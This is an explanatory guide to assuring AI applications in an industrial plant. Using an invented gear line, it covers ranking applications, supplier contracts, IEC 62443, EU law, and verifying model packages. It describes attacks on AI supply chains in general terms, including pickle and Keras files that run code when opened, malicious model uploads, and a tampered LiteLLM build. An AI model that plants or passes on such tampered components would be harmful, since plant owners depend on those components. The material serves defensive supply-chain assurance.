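It makes sense for a plant owner to decide first which tasks need AI at all, then work out which applications depend on which others, and finally rank the applications by how much damage a wrong output could do. Examining every application as thoroughly as the most dangerous one would put much of the effort into software that can do little harm.

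### Whether to use AI at all

CISA and its partners advise owners to compare AI with other technologies before adopting it, and to ask whether an established one would meet the need. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost, the effect on safety, and the owner's capacity to maintain the system.

The agencies illustrate this with a fictional organisation that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. It also wants false alarms to be rare. Targets like these give the owner grounds for ending a project that misses them. The example is weaker on risk. The only risk it lists is that the plant might replace equipment too early, but a failure the system missed would probably cost far more.

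On the gear line, application A has a good case for using AI, since few engineers could write fixed rules that find cracks in photographs. The case for B is less obvious, because B reads a defect rate and moves a setpoint up or down, and a control engineer could write a rule for that in a form everyone at the plant could read. Supplier B's model may still do better than such a rule, but the owner should ask how many more cracked gears it would prevent before letting a trained model adjust the furnace setpoint.

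The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce false but plausible answers. The advice concerns only physical safety, so it would allow a language model in application C that drafts steel orders, but hardly one that decides when operators may override the furnace's gas cut-off. Language models have improved a great deal since the agencies published this in December 2025, which weakens the argument but doesn't remove it. A safety function has to work on the rare day when someone needs it, and an owner would struggle to show that a language model's error rate is low enough.

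The guidance is milder about AI in general, stating that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that owners should "limit" its active control of equipment without a human in the loop. This does not forbid Application B from changing a setpoint without approval, but an owner who follows the guidance would need a reason for leaving the operator out.

### Listing the applications and what depends on them

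CISA recommends keeping an inventory of all AI components and any other components that rely on them. For each application, the owner can record the supplier and version, the embedded model and who trained it, the data sources, every recipient of the output, and every value the application has permission to change.

The recipients of an application's output are the hardest to identify, because purchase records don't show them. Where applications publish messages to topics, the integrator has to read the subscriptions from the messaging software's configuration. Sometimes a person passes the output on, such as a shift manager who copies the defect rate into a spreadsheet that the purchasing department uses. A plant can also acquire AI without knowing it. The agencies note that certain OT devices now have AI built in, and that it may need an internet connection to work.

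The gear line's inventory contains three applications and at least three embedded models. The camera, the furnace's temperature sensor and the order system supply the data. A sends its defect rate to B and its count of good gears to C. B sends the setpoint to the furnace controller and to C, and C sends orders to the purchasing software. Two connections are easy to forget. Pictures go back to supplier A for retraining, and the update tool can replace any application on the edge device.

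Many organisations appear to lack such a record. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports on a survey about AI threats to OT by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which found that 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the live AI deployments, 26% can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could do so, so the true share could be between about a quarter and a half.

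A typical third-party AI system involves an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor whose equipment the AI connects to. In the survey report, SANS instructor Michael Hoffman states that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the control system. Each company can describe its own part correctly and still leave the owner without an answer. Documenting this is the job of the owner, or of an integrator whose contract includes it.

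The percentages are a rough guide at best. Neither Help Net Security nor SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announced the results, gives the number of respondents or explains how SANS recruited them. SANS also arranged for a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security vendor, to present the findings alongside Hoffman.

A second survey, by Takepoint Research, had a similar result but covered a narrower subject, the use of AI for OT cybersecurity, such as detecting intruders. Only 11.9% of respondents had a formal, reviewed map of the AI decisions that could directly affect equipment, safety systems or continued production (Nozomi Networks, 2026). The sponsors, Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, both sell OT security products, and the announcement gives no sample size. The questionnaire, *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (Takepoint Research, 2026), was an anonymous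 web form that took four to five minutes and promised "No vendor agenda". Its question on mapping covers all AI-driven decisions in the respondent's OT environment, but people who answer a cybersecurity survey may not know what the production engineers have mapped.

### Tracing the paths to equipment

An inventory becomes useful once the owner can follow each path from an output to a machine. Working backwards is usually easier. The engineer lists every controller value that software can change, finds out which program changes it and where that program gets its input, and continues until reaching a sensor or a person. An engineer working forwards from application A would have to guess who uses the defect rate, whereas tracing back from the furnace setpoint leads through B to A and then to the camera.

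Some paths are slow or indirect. C has no access to the furnace controller, but its schedule determines how many gears enter the furnace and when. Supplier A's data scientists have no access to the plant, but the next model they train will affect the setpoint.

Attackers do the same tracing. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos found several state-aligned groups had begun to map control loops in 2025. The groups look for engineering workstations and copy configuration and alarm files to learn where commands originate and how they reach equipment. The owner's finished map would save them that work. CISA counts network diagrams and asset inventories among the data that most need protection, so the map should not be kept on a shared drive that every supplier can open.

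### What determines the ranking

The natural starting point is what an application is permitted to do. Some applications only report, as a defect counter does, while others advise an operator, act once someone approves, or act alone. CISA uses a simpler distinction between passive and active AI. The plant can review passive AI's recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes, but with active AI, a problem can grow before operators notice it.

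Approval protects the plant only when the approver knows something the application does not. Suppose B had to ask before each change. With oil on A's lens, the operator would see a defect rate of 5.9% and a request to lower the furnace temperature by 2 degrees, and would have no reason to refuse. B could send a request every ten minutes, or 144 a day, and after a week most operators would probably approve them without looking. One request per shift, with photographs of the flagged gears, would be a better safeguard because the operator could see the oil.

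The owner also needs to know the worst credible consequence of a wrong output, which software specialists can rarely work out alone. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder switched the valves of a refrigeration system to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Those valves are two values among hundreds on a software diagram, but a refrigeration engineer would have known that they mattered. Harm is not credible if independent equipment prevents it, so an owner who has tested the furnace's gas cut-off need not assume that B could melt the furnace.

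A mistake that takes a week to do harm is also less dangerous than one that takes a minute, provided somebody notices it and can act. Many plants do not know whether they could fall back on manual operation. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports another SANS survey, of 696 practitioners, in which only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, 34% thought them partially capable, and 40% did not know. All of the security chiefs who answered, a smaller group, expected their plants to keep running through a complete failure of office IT. In that survey, running by hand meant doing without central supervisory control, which is harder than switching off one AI application. Even so, an owner who plans to rely on manual operation should try it before counting it in an application's favour.

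Finally, a later step may catch the error, but only if it has independent information about the gears, which B lacks.

The joint guidance has no formula for combining these four considerations. Adding up points would work poorly, since a low score for permissions could cancel out a high score for consequences. A simple alternative is to use three levels of assurance. At the basic level, the owner records the application and applies ordinary IT security. At the moderate level, the owner accepts the supplier's evidence after checking that it fits the plant. At the strong level, the owner needs their own evidence from the actual production line.

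The worst credible consequence sets an application's starting assurance level. The owner lowers it by one step if an independent check would catch the error in time. When applications form a chain, the most important rule is that each one needs at least the level of any application that acts on its output, unless something independent would stop a wrong value first.

### The gear line ranked

Suppose the plant tests the hardness of a few gears every eight hours, and gears come out soft once the furnace is 10 degrees below its normal setpoint. If oil reaches the lens just after a test and B lowers the setpoint by 2 degrees every ten minutes, the furnace is too cool after 50 minutes. At 10,000 gears a day, the plant makes about 3,000 soft gears before the next test. These numbers, like the others for the gear line, are invented.

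| | A: crack detection | B: furnace setpoint | C: scheduling and steel orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Sort gears; only report to B and C | Act alone | Act alone |
| Worst credible consequence | Through B, thousands of soft or cracked gears | Thousands of soft or cracked gears | Unneeded steel, late deliveries |
| Time to intervene | Under an hour | Under an hour | Days, until the steel arrives |
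| Would a later step notice? | B and C would not; the hardness test may take eight hours | A cannot see soft gears; the hardness test may take eight hours | Probably not before the next stock count |
| Assurance needed | Strong | Strong | Moderate |

A ranks above C even though C acts alone and A only sends its count to the furnace. If A were used only for sorting, it could let through about 100 cracked gears on an ordinary day, and moderate assurance might be enough. But because A is connected to B, it can spoil thirty times as many gears in one shift. Supplier A may find the owner's questions excessive for a camera that counts cracks, and the owner will have to explain what the count now controls.

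Attackers have also exploited software that only reports results. SentinelLabs, a security research group, uncovered a sabotage program called fast16, with core components from 2005. According to Help Net Security, it spreads through Windows networks and alters the results of engineering simulations, in one case only when the simulated material reaches a density typical of compressed uranium or plutonium. It never touches machinery. Engineers received wrong results with no sign of a fault. The program contained no AI, but it worked because people would use the results to build something.

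The shared edge device, messaging software and update tool also need strong assurance because they can all change what B receives or does, even though none of them makes predictions.

An owner who finds this too expensive can change the chain. If B only advised, and an operator set the temperature from the hardness tests, A could return to moderate assurance. Requiring a buyer to approve steel orders above a certain size would bring C down to basic assurance. Fixed limits on B's output may also reduce the worst credible consequence. Changes that raise an application's level are easier to miss, because a new subscriber to the defect rate can raise A's level without any change to A itself. The integrator should therefore review the ranking whenever anyone adds a connection.

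### What the security levels of IEC 62443 measure

Suppliers of industrial products often quote a security level from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial automation and control systems. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), an overview from an alliance within the International Society of Automation, defines four levels.

| Level | Protects against | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
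|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | – |
| SL2 | Intentional violation | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL3 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| SL4 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* lists criminals and lone hackers as the typical attackers at SL2, hacktivists and terrorists at SL3, and nation states at SL4. These labels help a buyer picture the levels, though a criminal group with enough money and enough control engineers would belong above SL2.

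The owner divides the plant into zones and the connections between them, assesses the risk to each, and sets a target security level for each. A product's capability level is the level its security functions can provide when the integrator configures them properly. The achieved level is what the installed system actually provides. A supplier who advertises SL3 is normally describing capability, and a careless installation can leave the plant well below that level. ISAGCA says the owner remains accountable for the security risk.

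Every level above SL1 describes an attacker, as PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* also points out, and no level describes how often a model is right. SL1 does cover mistakes, such as a technician changing the wrong setting, but a film of oil violates no security rule. An edge device that met SL4 would still pass the false rate of 5.9% to B, protected from tampering. Safety integrity levels, which come from functional safety and also run from 1 to 4, are easy to confuse with security levels. They measure how dependably a protective function such as the gas cut-off works, and they don't show whether A can recognise a crack either.

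The boundary between SL2 and SL3 depends partly on attackers' knowledge of the industry, which they have often lacked. Help Net Security reports that ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had a function that was meant to raise chlorine levels but only added text to a file. AI may make such knowledge easier to get. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used commercial AI models for much of the technical work of breaching nine Mexican government bodies. Breaking into government networks takes different skills from damaging a furnace, but an owner choosing a target level should be wary of assuming that attackers with generic skills will stay ignorant of the plant.

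The owner needs both rankings, and an application can rank differently in each. C places orders through the purchasing software, so thieves may find it more attractive than a crack detector. C could therefore need a higher security level than A but less evidence that its forecasts are right.

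## What to require of the supplier and what the law requires

After ranking the applications, the plant owner decides how much evidence to ask of each supplier. Supplier C's own test reports may be enough for a scheduling program that needs moderate assurance. A and B need evidence from the actual line, which the owner can collect only with the suppliers' cooperation. That cooperation is much easier to get before signing, because a supplier who already has the order has little reason to hand over anything that neither the contract nor the law requires.

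CISA and its partners advise owners to write their requests into contracts, and they name most of the items worth requesting. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries, including Japan, Singapore and the United States, also offer guidance, though it covers AI supply chains in general rather than factories in particular. For many risks, it includes a key question that a buyer can put to a supplier almost unchanged, such as where the training data come from or how the supplier knows that nobody has tampered with a saved model.

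### Evidence to request

| Item | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and known limits | What the supplier designed the application to do | Whether it suits another use, such as steering a furnace |
| Test results with their conditions | How often the model was wrong on the supplier's data | How often it will be wrong at this plant |
| Origin of the model and training data | Who had the chance to alter them, and whether the data resemble the plant's | Whether anyone did alter them |
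| Bill of materials | Whether the product contains a component with a known fault | Faults that nobody has found yet, and accuracy |
| External connections | Which connections the plant's firewall has to allow | Connections that the supplier forgot or hid |
| Support period | How long the supplier will fix security faults | Whether the model will still fit the plant by then |
| Notice of model changes | When to test again | Whether the new model is better |
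| Notice of wrong advice | Problems that other customers have found | Problems that nobody has noticed |
| Right to test | Nothing until the owner uses it, then how the application behaves on the owner's own gears | Conditions that the tests did not include |
| Right to switch AI features off | That the owner may run the line without them | Whether the plant can do so in practice |

The statement of intended use usually gets too little attention. Supplier A sells a gear sorter, and its documents will probably describe only that use. The owner should tell the supplier that the defect rate also sets a furnace temperature, and ask for a written answer on whether the application supports that use. If it does, the owner can ask how many gears the rate is calculated over, whether it includes gears that a worker later cleared, and what the application publishes when the camera fails.

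Accurate test results can still mislead if defects are more common in the test set than on the production line. Suppose supplier A tested its model on 500 cracked and 500 sound gears, and it flagged 475 of the cracked gears and 10 of the sound ones. About 98% of the flagged gears were cracked. On the gear line, where one gear in a hundred is cracked, only about 32% of flagged gears would be cracked at the same error rates. CISA accordingly tells owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

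The number of cracked gears in the test matters too. If A found 38 out of 40, its detection rate was 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. With 380 out of 400, the range narrows to 92% to 97%. To interpret a supplier's 95%, the owner also needs to know how many cracked gears were tested.

### What a bill of materials contains

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts of a product. For ordinary software, it gives each component's name, version, maker and dependencies. If researchers find a serious fault in a widely used image library, the owner can search all three applications' lists for it in a few minutes. Without the lists, the owner has to write to each supplier and wait for a reply.

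Component lists vary in depth. A list of only top-level components names the libraries the supplier chose, but not the libraries those depend on, which may contain the fault. The owner should therefore ask for a list that covers all levels.

According to CISA, the minimum contents of a software bill of materials are the same for AI software as for any other, though a paper from the G7 countries discusses possible additions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations also require an AI bill of materials. It advises choosing models whose documentation lists their known limitations and the sources of their training data. For application A, an AI bill of materials might name the public image model that the supplier started from, the company that adapted it, the sets of gear photographs used in training, and the steel grades that those photographs do not include. The owner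 would see from the last entry that the photographs do not cover a new grade with a duller surface.

A bill of materials is only the supplier's own account. The owner can confirm parts of it with the cryptographic checks described in the next section, but those checks cannot show whether the training photographs had correct labels.

### Sample terms for application A

The owner's lawyers would have to turn the following terms into a contract, and the numbers are invented.

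1. **Use.** The application sorts gears after cooling and reports a defect rate. Supplier A knows that another application uses this rate to set a furnace temperature. The rate is the percentage of the last 500 photographed gears that the application flagged.
2. **Performance.** In a test on gears that the owner selects, including at least 400 cracked ones, the application finds at least 95% of the cracks and raises false alarms on no more than 2% of the sound gears.
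3. **Origin.** Supplier A names every company that trained or adapted the model and describes the training data, including the steel grades and lighting that they cover.
4. **Bill of materials.** Each version comes with a complete list of its software, models and datasets.
5. **Connections.** The application works without an internet connection. Photographs leave the plant only when the owner sends them, and supplier A may use them only to improve this application.
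6. **Changes.** Supplier A gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the thresholds, the image processing or the definition of the rate. It supplies results for the old and new versions on the same photographs. No change installs itself, and security fixes arrive separately from model changes.
7. **Wrong results.** If supplier A learns from any customer or from its own tests that the application can give wrong results under conditions that may occur at this plant, it tells the owner within two working days.
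8. **Support.** Supplier A fixes security faults for ten years and keeps the previous version available.
9. **Testing.** The owner, or a laboratory bound to secrecy, may test the application at any time, including with altered photographs.
10. **Switching off.** The owner can switch the model off without the supplier's help. The application then reports the defect rate as unavailable and never as zero.

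Term 6 helps the chain most. It needs to name the thresholds and the definition of the rate because a supplier could change either one and still truthfully say that the model was the same. Separating security fixes from model changes also matters because, if one update contained both, the owner would have to either leave a known security fault unfixed while testing the new model or install a model that nobody had tested with B.

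Term 7 follows a request in CISA's guidance that vendors disclose any indication that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A supplier may resist, since nearly every model is wrong sometimes and an unqualified promise would require it to send notices every day. The condition about this plant limits the number of notices, but the supplier can apply it only if it knows the plant's steel, lighting and camera.

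### What an app-store listing establishes

Siemens' *Cybersecurity Baseline for Marketplace Sellers and Digital Products* (2026) sets out what Siemens requires of companies that sell through its Xcelerator Marketplace. An owner who buys application A through another Siemens store should ask whether the same terms apply there.

| | Main contents |
|---|---|
| What the seller must do unasked | Develop software securely; repair vulnerabilities for the product's expected time of use; sign software digitally; warn customers of threats, incidents and vulnerabilities likely to affect them materially; keep customer data out of AI training unless the customer consents |
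| What the seller must do on request | Provide a bill of materials, documents showing that the product meets legal requirements, information about the use of AI, and written evidence that the seller follows these terms |
| What others may do but need not | The customer or Siemens may test the product for malicious code and vulnerabilities; Siemens may assess the seller's security |

A listing is therefore evidence that the seller has accepted some useful duties, but not that anyone has examined the application. The terms explicitly make testing optional for both Siemens and the customer, so each could easily assume that the other had done it. The owner can ask Siemens whether it tested this application and, if so, which version.

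The duties also do not cover everything the gear line needs. Siemens sets no accuracy requirements and does not require sellers to announce a new model. The right to test covers malicious code and vulnerabilities, but not errors such as mistaking scratches for cracks. The seller only has to take appropriate measures to bind subcontractors to similar obligations "within a reasonable time", so the company that trained A's embedded model may not be bound yet.

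The clause on information about AI is probably the owner's best basis for requesting information, because it is broad enough to cover test results and the origin of the model. The owner must also decide whether to let supplier A retrain its model on photographs from the line, which the clause on training data forbids without the owner's agreement. Anyone who breaks the terms risks losing the contract and their place in the marketplace. Those penalties may worry a seller, but they do not compensate the owner for soft gears, so the owner should repeat the important duties in its own contract.

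### Secrecy and independent assessment

Suppliers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A competitor could copy training methods that took years to develop, the training photographs may show other customers' parts, and a detailed list of components would help an intruder choose an attack. But the owner needs more than a sales brochure to justify letting a model adjust a furnace.

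The conflict is limited because most of the evidence concerns how the product behaves. To judge whether A can feed B, the owner needs A's error rates, the conditions in which they hold, and the exact meaning of the defect rate, none of which reveals how supplier A trained the model. A supplier who will not hand over the bill of materials could let the owner's engineers read it on site, or promise to say within a day whether the product contains a given component.

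An independent laboratory can help with the rest. The supplier gives it the application, the owner gives it photographs of gears, and the laboratory reports the results to both without sharing either side's material with the other. Siemens accepts more general outside evidence from its sellers, such as a SOC 2 audit report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and uses a questionnaire if the seller has neither. These audits examine how a company manages information security, so a supplier could pass one and still sell an application that detects cracks poorly.

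Independent assessment of the model itself is difficult because there are few agreed standards to test it against. CISA notes that current international technical standards for AI are aimed broadly at office IT. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, an Oxford University research centre, also lists missing metrics and standards among the obstacles to obtaining assurance. An owner who pays for an assessment should therefore specify which gears and steel grades to test, and with how much oil on the lens. The result applies only to the version tested, so the laboratory should keep the photographs and run them again whenever the model changes.

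A small manufacturer may be unable to negotiate with a large supplier, but it can still decide what it connects to the furnace. If a supplier refuses every requirement, the owner can choose another supplier or limit what the application does. For example, B could recommend temperatures instead of setting them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

EU law turns some of these requests into duties, though it does so in stages.

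| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for putting the new Product Liability Directive into national law |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
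| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for requirements on high-risk AI in machinery to apply |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. According to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*, supplier A is a manufacturer under the Act if its product reaches the EU market, even if it has no office there. The Act generally doesn't cover standalone cloud services, so it might not apply to supplier C's scheduler if that were offered only as a website.

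Since September, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report, due within 14 days after a remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. They submit the reports through a single website to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

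The plant owner does not receive these reports. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users and, where necessary, explain what they can do. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, so the contract should set one. An owner who discovers a fault cannot yet report it through the website. ENISA plans to add voluntary reports later, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

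Only security events trigger the reporting duty. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who compromises the channel through which a manufacturer releases security updates. The duty would also apply if an intruder used supplier A's update channel to install a tampered model. It would not apply to a newly discovered vulnerability that nobody has exploited, or to oil on the lens.

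The main duties start in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including open-source ones, so that these do not compromise the product's security. A's embedded model would presumably count as a component, but the duty does not cover whether the model can recognise a crack.

Manufacturers will also have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long users can reasonably expect to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter, and manufacturers must state its end date at purchase. The owner of a furnace that will run for 20 years can therefore argue for more than five years of support, but isn't guaranteed to get it. Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from changes in function where technically feasible, as in term 6 of the sample contract. Automatic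 security updates may be switched on by default, but the manufacturer has to explain how to turn them off.

The Act requires every manufacturer to draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the top-level components, but the manufacturer decides whether users may see it. An authority can demand the technical documentation if it gives reasons. The buyer gets a declaration of conformity and user information, which includes the intended purpose, known circumstances that could create security risks and, for products meant to go into other products, what an integrator needs to comply with the Act. For bills of materials, the Siemens terms place stricter duties to customers on marketplace sellers than EU law does.

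The 2027 duties apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The reporting duty already applies to older products, but for everything else, the owner of a gear line built in 2026 has to rely mainly on the contract.

### Machinery and the AI Act

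The Machinery Regulation sets the health and safety requirements a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers software, cybersecurity and AI more fully than the directive it replaces, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

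The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include certain safety components of products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that category in July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if it serves to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for the non-safety aspects of quality control, automation or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

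Application A does quality control and B does optimisation, so on an ordinary reading neither is high-risk. B is less certain because, under the exception, it would qualify as a safety component if a wrong setpoint could start a fire, whatever its supplier called it. If an independent gas cut-off reliably prevents the fire, the owner has a strong argument that B's failure endangers nobody, and should keep the test records that support it.

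Even a high-risk application in a machine now falls mostly outside the AI Act, because the amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. In exchange, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. EUROGIP cautions that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

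Article 25 of the AI Act is useful but may be dropped in the move. It covers companies that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. As amended, it obliges the original provider to share technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change. It also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. Article 25 does not apply to AI in machinery, and the European Union did not include it among the provisions that the Commission has to carry over. An owner can still copy its wording into a contract, and a supplier who sells in other sectors may have to offer the same things there anyway.

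Even if no application is high-risk, the AI Act requires the plant owner, as a company that uses AI, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The measures must take account of the setting and what the staff already know, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For the gear line, a short course on what the defect rate means and how it can go wrong would be a sensible way to comply.

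### Who pays when a product is defective

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer and against the maker of a defective component. The directive entitles individuals, not companies, to compensation and excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. The plant owner therefore could not use it to recover the cost of 3,000 soft gears.

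The owner could, however, face a claim itself. If a soft gear broke in a car and injured the driver, the driver could claim against both the carmaker and the plant owner, as the maker of the gear. The driver probably could not claim against supplier A, because its software helped to make the gear but is not part of it. The owner could then recover any compensation it paid from supplier A only if their contract allowed it.

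### Voluntary guidance in the United States

CISA's guidance has no deadlines or fines, so a US plant owner who wants to enforce any of it has to put it in a contract. But it addresses the gear line's problems more closely than the binding EU rules do. It calls for vendors to disclose wrong advice, lets operators decide when AI features run, and suggests asking whether a product can work without the vendor's cloud. The Cyber Resilience Act carries penalties but covers only security. American owners may still benefit from it, because a supplier that sells in both markets will have to draw up a bill of materials for Europe and could share it with them at little extra cost.

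### One failure and four companies

Suppose that in March 2028 supplier A releases a retrained model that counts deep scratches as defects. The defect rate rises from 2.93% to 4%, B cools the furnace, and the plant makes 3,000 soft gears before a hardness test reveals the problem. All the applications went on sale after December 2027, so the Cyber Resilience Act applies to them in full.

| | Duties under the EU rules described here | What a contract could add |
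|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | Keep the product secure; no report, because there was no vulnerability or security incident | Notice of the new model, with results for both versions |
| Supplier B | Keep the product secure | A statement of what input B expects and how it reacts to other input |
| Integrator | Probably none for the connection, unless it sells the combination as its own product | A check of the connection after every change |
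| Plant owner | Support staff's understanding of AI; answer for defective gears that injure people | A duty to pass A's notices on to the integrator |

Supplier A can point out that its application sorts gears as described, and that other customers wanted it to count scratches. Supplier B can show that its application responded correctly to a rate of 4%. The integrator connected the two using a description that was accurate at the time, and may have finished its work before the retrained model came out. If the contracts don't cover this situation, each company has a reasonable defence and the owner bears the loss.

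Plexal and GCSCC use the term "grey zones" for areas where control or accountability is unclear, such as when organisations share data, models or infrastructure without managing the risks together. Before a workshop on the subject, they surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations in sectors such as transport, finance and defence. Of these, 78% (about 14 people) reported that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% (about 5) that it had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. So small a survey cannot show how common limited visibility is in factories, but it suggests that organisations with an interest in AI security have this problem too.

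Legal responsibility would be clearer if the integrator sold the whole chain under its own name. It would then be the manufacturer of the combined product and would have to exercise due diligence over A and B, but still only for security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that contracts set out how the parties share responsibility. For the gear line, these terms could be a single page that makes the integrator responsible for the connection between A and B, requires it to test the connection before any new version goes live, and requires both suppliers to send it their change notices.

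The integrator will want an annual fee for this and will probably cap its liability, perhaps at the price of the original work. Three thousand soft gears could cost more than that, especially if some have already reached a customer. The owner would have to pay the difference or insure against it.

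## Verifying that the delivered application and model are genuine

Before application A reaches the gear line, one company may train the model, supplier A packages it, an app store distributes the package and an update tool installs it. Somebody could alter the files at any of these steps. The owner can check before installation that the package came from supplier A and that nobody has changed it since supplier A signed it. A poor crack detector will still pass both checks if it is the one supplier A meant to deliver.

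### Checks before installation

The simplest check uses a hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to create two files with the same hash. The owner's engineer calculates the hash of the delivered package and compares it with the one supplier A gave. The comparison catches damaged downloads and tampering in transit, but only if the supplier's hash arrived by a separate route, because an intruder who replaces the file on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it.

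A digital signature removes the need for a separate route each time. Supplier A signs the file's hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A certificate signed by an organisation that the owner already trusts shows that the public key belongs to Supplier A. The engineer should confirm that the signature matches the file, that the certificate was valid at the time of signing and that its issuer has not revoked it.

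The engineer also has to check the name on the certificate, because a valid signature from the wrong company doesn't show that the software is genuine. In *Signing the Future* (2026), published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Mihai Maruseac, who leads its AI working group, gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offer. One account belongs to Meta, and others to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that users can't rely on a familiar name.

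The next check is of the build record, which suppliers often call provenance. It is a signed statement of which system built the package, from which source code and by which process. The owner should compare these details, character by character, with those supplier A normally uses. In October 2026, an attacker released a malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to language models. The build record of its container image gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). An automatic rule that accepts only the exact name would catch the extra hyphen, which an engineer could miss.

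A build record is only as trustworthy as the system that produced it. SLSA defines a widely used set of levels for build systems, and its post *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains the main difference between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing key. A supplier can tell the owner which level its build system meets without revealing anything about its model.

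The engineer then unpacks the application and compares its contents with the bill of materials. An unlisted library or a model file with the wrong hash is a reason to stop and ask. This check is weaker if supplier A's build system generated the list from the finished package, because a model that had already been swapped would be listed with its own hash.

Finally, a scanner searches the package for known malware, vulnerable libraries and suspicious instructions. It can find a good deal in ordinary code but much less in a model, because nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, as Maruseac points out. The engineer should scan on an isolated computer, because opening certain model files is enough to start an attack.

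### Model files that run code when opened

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, and a description of how to combine them, but some file formats can store more than that. Python's general-purpose format, pickle, saves an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer. If an attacker has added code to a pickle file, opening the file runs that code before the model is even used.

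Keras, a popular toolkit for building models, lets developers add their own code to a model through a "Lambda layer". Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) warn in *AIBoMGen* that an attacker can use such a layer in the same way. Safe loading blocks this unless someone bypasses the setting.

| Format | What the file stores | Can opening it run code from the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, used in many PyTorch files | Instructions for rebuilding a Python object | Yes, unless the program loads only the weights |
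| Keras with a Lambda layer | Weights, structure and the developer's code | Yes, unless safe loading is on |
| Safetensors | Named blocks of numbers | No |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of standard operations | Not normally; unusual operations need separate code |

The owner can require Safetensors or ONNX in the contract with little extra work for the supplier. Application A would still contain Python code, for instance to crop the photographs and apply the threshold, so the package could still carry malware. But an engineer can read that code, and an ordinary scanner can search it. A safe format also doesn't prevent an attacker from choosing weights that make the model pass cracked gears.

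### Signing the model as well as the package

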